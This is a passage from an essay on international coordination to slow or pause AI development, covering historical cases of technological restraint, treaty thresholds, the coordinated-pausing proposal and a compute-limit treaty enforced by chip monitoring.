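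On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards nuclear limits, though Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that there was no timetable and that Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals. At best, the meeting started a process that might one day produce limits.

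### Technologies that people did not pursue

People can hold back a technology without a treaty. Katja Grace's 2022 essay on slowing AI lists technologies that people have slowed or given up despite their apparent value, including human cloning, genetically modified food, nuclear power, geoengineering, and a strep throat vaccine that American regulators kept out of human trials for decades. The national bans on pregnancies with edited embryos are similar, since no worldwide treaty requires them.

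Grace's list refutes the claim that people always build whatever they can. But few of these technologies would have let one country defeat another. A country without human cloning loses almost nothing to a country that has it, so *l* is close to zero and restraint is easy. Cost also did much to slow nuclear power. Restraint can do harm, too, as the vaccine shows.

The choice of cases can mislead in a more general way. Suppose governments give up 60 of 80 technologies that offer little advantage, but only two of 20 that offer a large one. A list of all 62 would make restraint look common, even though governments gave up only one in ten of the powerful technologies. Lists of treaties have the same bias, because governments prefer to give up weapons they don't much want. But lists may also understate restraint by leaving out technologies that people stopped working on before anyone learned how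 powerful they would have been.

The closest precedent for pausing AI research may be the pause in gene-splicing research. In 1974 prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the dangers. Researchers largely complied, and in 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules under which work could resume. But the field was small and depended on public grants, few companies were yet involved, and the pause lasted only months.

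### Authorities, taxes, defences and thresholds

A central authority can end a prisoner's dilemma if it is stronger than any of the players. The hockey league could bar players without helmets from the ice, and the Tokugawa shoguns could crush a lord who started a war. No authority has this kind of power over the United States or China. One that did would be dangerous, because whoever controlled it would have no rival. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody would turn it into a permanent tyranny, the chance over 30 years would be 26%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 3%. Keeping the yearly chance low depends heavily on courts, divided control and narrow powers, and on whether they survive an emergency.

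Taxes need less supervision than bans, but someone still has to collect them. In Scott Alexander's fish-farming example, a farmer gains $299 a month by switching off his filter, so a $300 monthly charge for running without one would keep every filter on. Sanctions and tariffs work similarly between states, but the countries that impose them also lose trade, which tempts them to stop.

Rivals can develop defensive technology without an agreement. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes an idea Nick Bostrom named in 2002, which is to speed up technologies that improve safety and slow down dangerous ones. A defence that lowers *l* lets a cautious side go without the dangerous tool. But some attacks may always be cheaper than the defence against them, and a defence can come too late or, like a missile shield, threaten the other side.

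Some agreements bind nobody until enough parties have joined, which removes the risk of going first. Their success depends on the threshold. Suppose the thousand farmers on the lake agree that filters become compulsory for members once 301 have signed. Each member would then earn $1 a month, while the 699 farmers outside would earn $301, so everyone would rather stay out. If the agreement takes effect only when all 1,000 have signed, a farmer who refuses leaves everyone, including himself, earning nothing, whereas signing earns him $700 a month. But any one farmer can then block the agreement or demand a payment for joining.

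The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect once 11 countries that together used at least two thirds of the chemicals had ratified it. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Companies were developing substitutes, which made joining cheaper. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named countries and has never taken effect, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A ratification threshold helps in a stag hunt, where each country wants to join if enough others do, but it doesn't stop members from cheating afterwards.

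### Proposed agreements on AI

The mildest proposals would have companies stop only when a test finds something dangerous. In the scheme that Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed in 2023, it works like this:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models.
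3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too.
4. Researchers study the danger and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Step 3 matters most to a company that fears its rivals. A company that stops alone falls behind, so it has a reason not to look too hard for dangers. If its rivals must stop as well, it loses much less by being honest about them. OpenAI took step 2 alone when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic released a stronger model six weeks later.

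Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails, or be required by law to pause. A shared auditor could also ease the competition-law problem that Amodei raised. None of the four settles how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, or which other models count as similar. A company under commercial pressure could easily argue that its own model was different.

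In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

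Their agreement would limit how much computation goes into training a model, measured by the number of arithmetic operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| below 10²² | no approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | allowed with approval and monitoring |
| above 10²⁴ | banned |

The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

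Inspectors would verify this by tracking chips. Like battleships, advanced AI chips are expensive and few factories can make them. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do much of the checking. Like the sensor at the missile factory, such a device could report a violation without exposing everything else a data centre does.

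Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster that small is not very dangerous today. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third. At that rate, after two years the same cluster could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in about five months. After a little over four years, training such a model would take fewer than 10²² operations, and nobody would have to report it.

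This is why their agreement also bans some research. That ban is much harder to verify than limits on chips, because research needs no factory and doesn't show up on satellite images. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the work. This approach was more promising when they wrote in 2025. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, and if a company can run thousands of copies of one, nobody can count the possible researchers. They warn that once AI can do much of this research, inspectors must control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require much more intrusive checks.

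Inspectors could also miss chips hidden before the agreement began. If a secret project needs a year to succeed and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it each month, it has a 28% chance of finishing undetected. If the monthly chance is 25%, that falls to 3%. Quick detection matters even more here than for missiles, because a successful project might leave other countries no chance to retaliate. A country could also break the agreement openly, by expelling inspectors and using chips it already has. Destroying existing chips would slow such a breakout by years, but Scher and colleagues would keep them so that people could go on using current AI.

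The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that refused to stop, and could go further. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to prevent. Countries outside the leading pair may also object to a council that begins with only two members and decides what everyone else may build.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse powers to track chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because a company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave it in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That argument is strong if superintelligence is close. If it is far away or impossible, people would live under surveillance without facing the danger it was meant to prevent.
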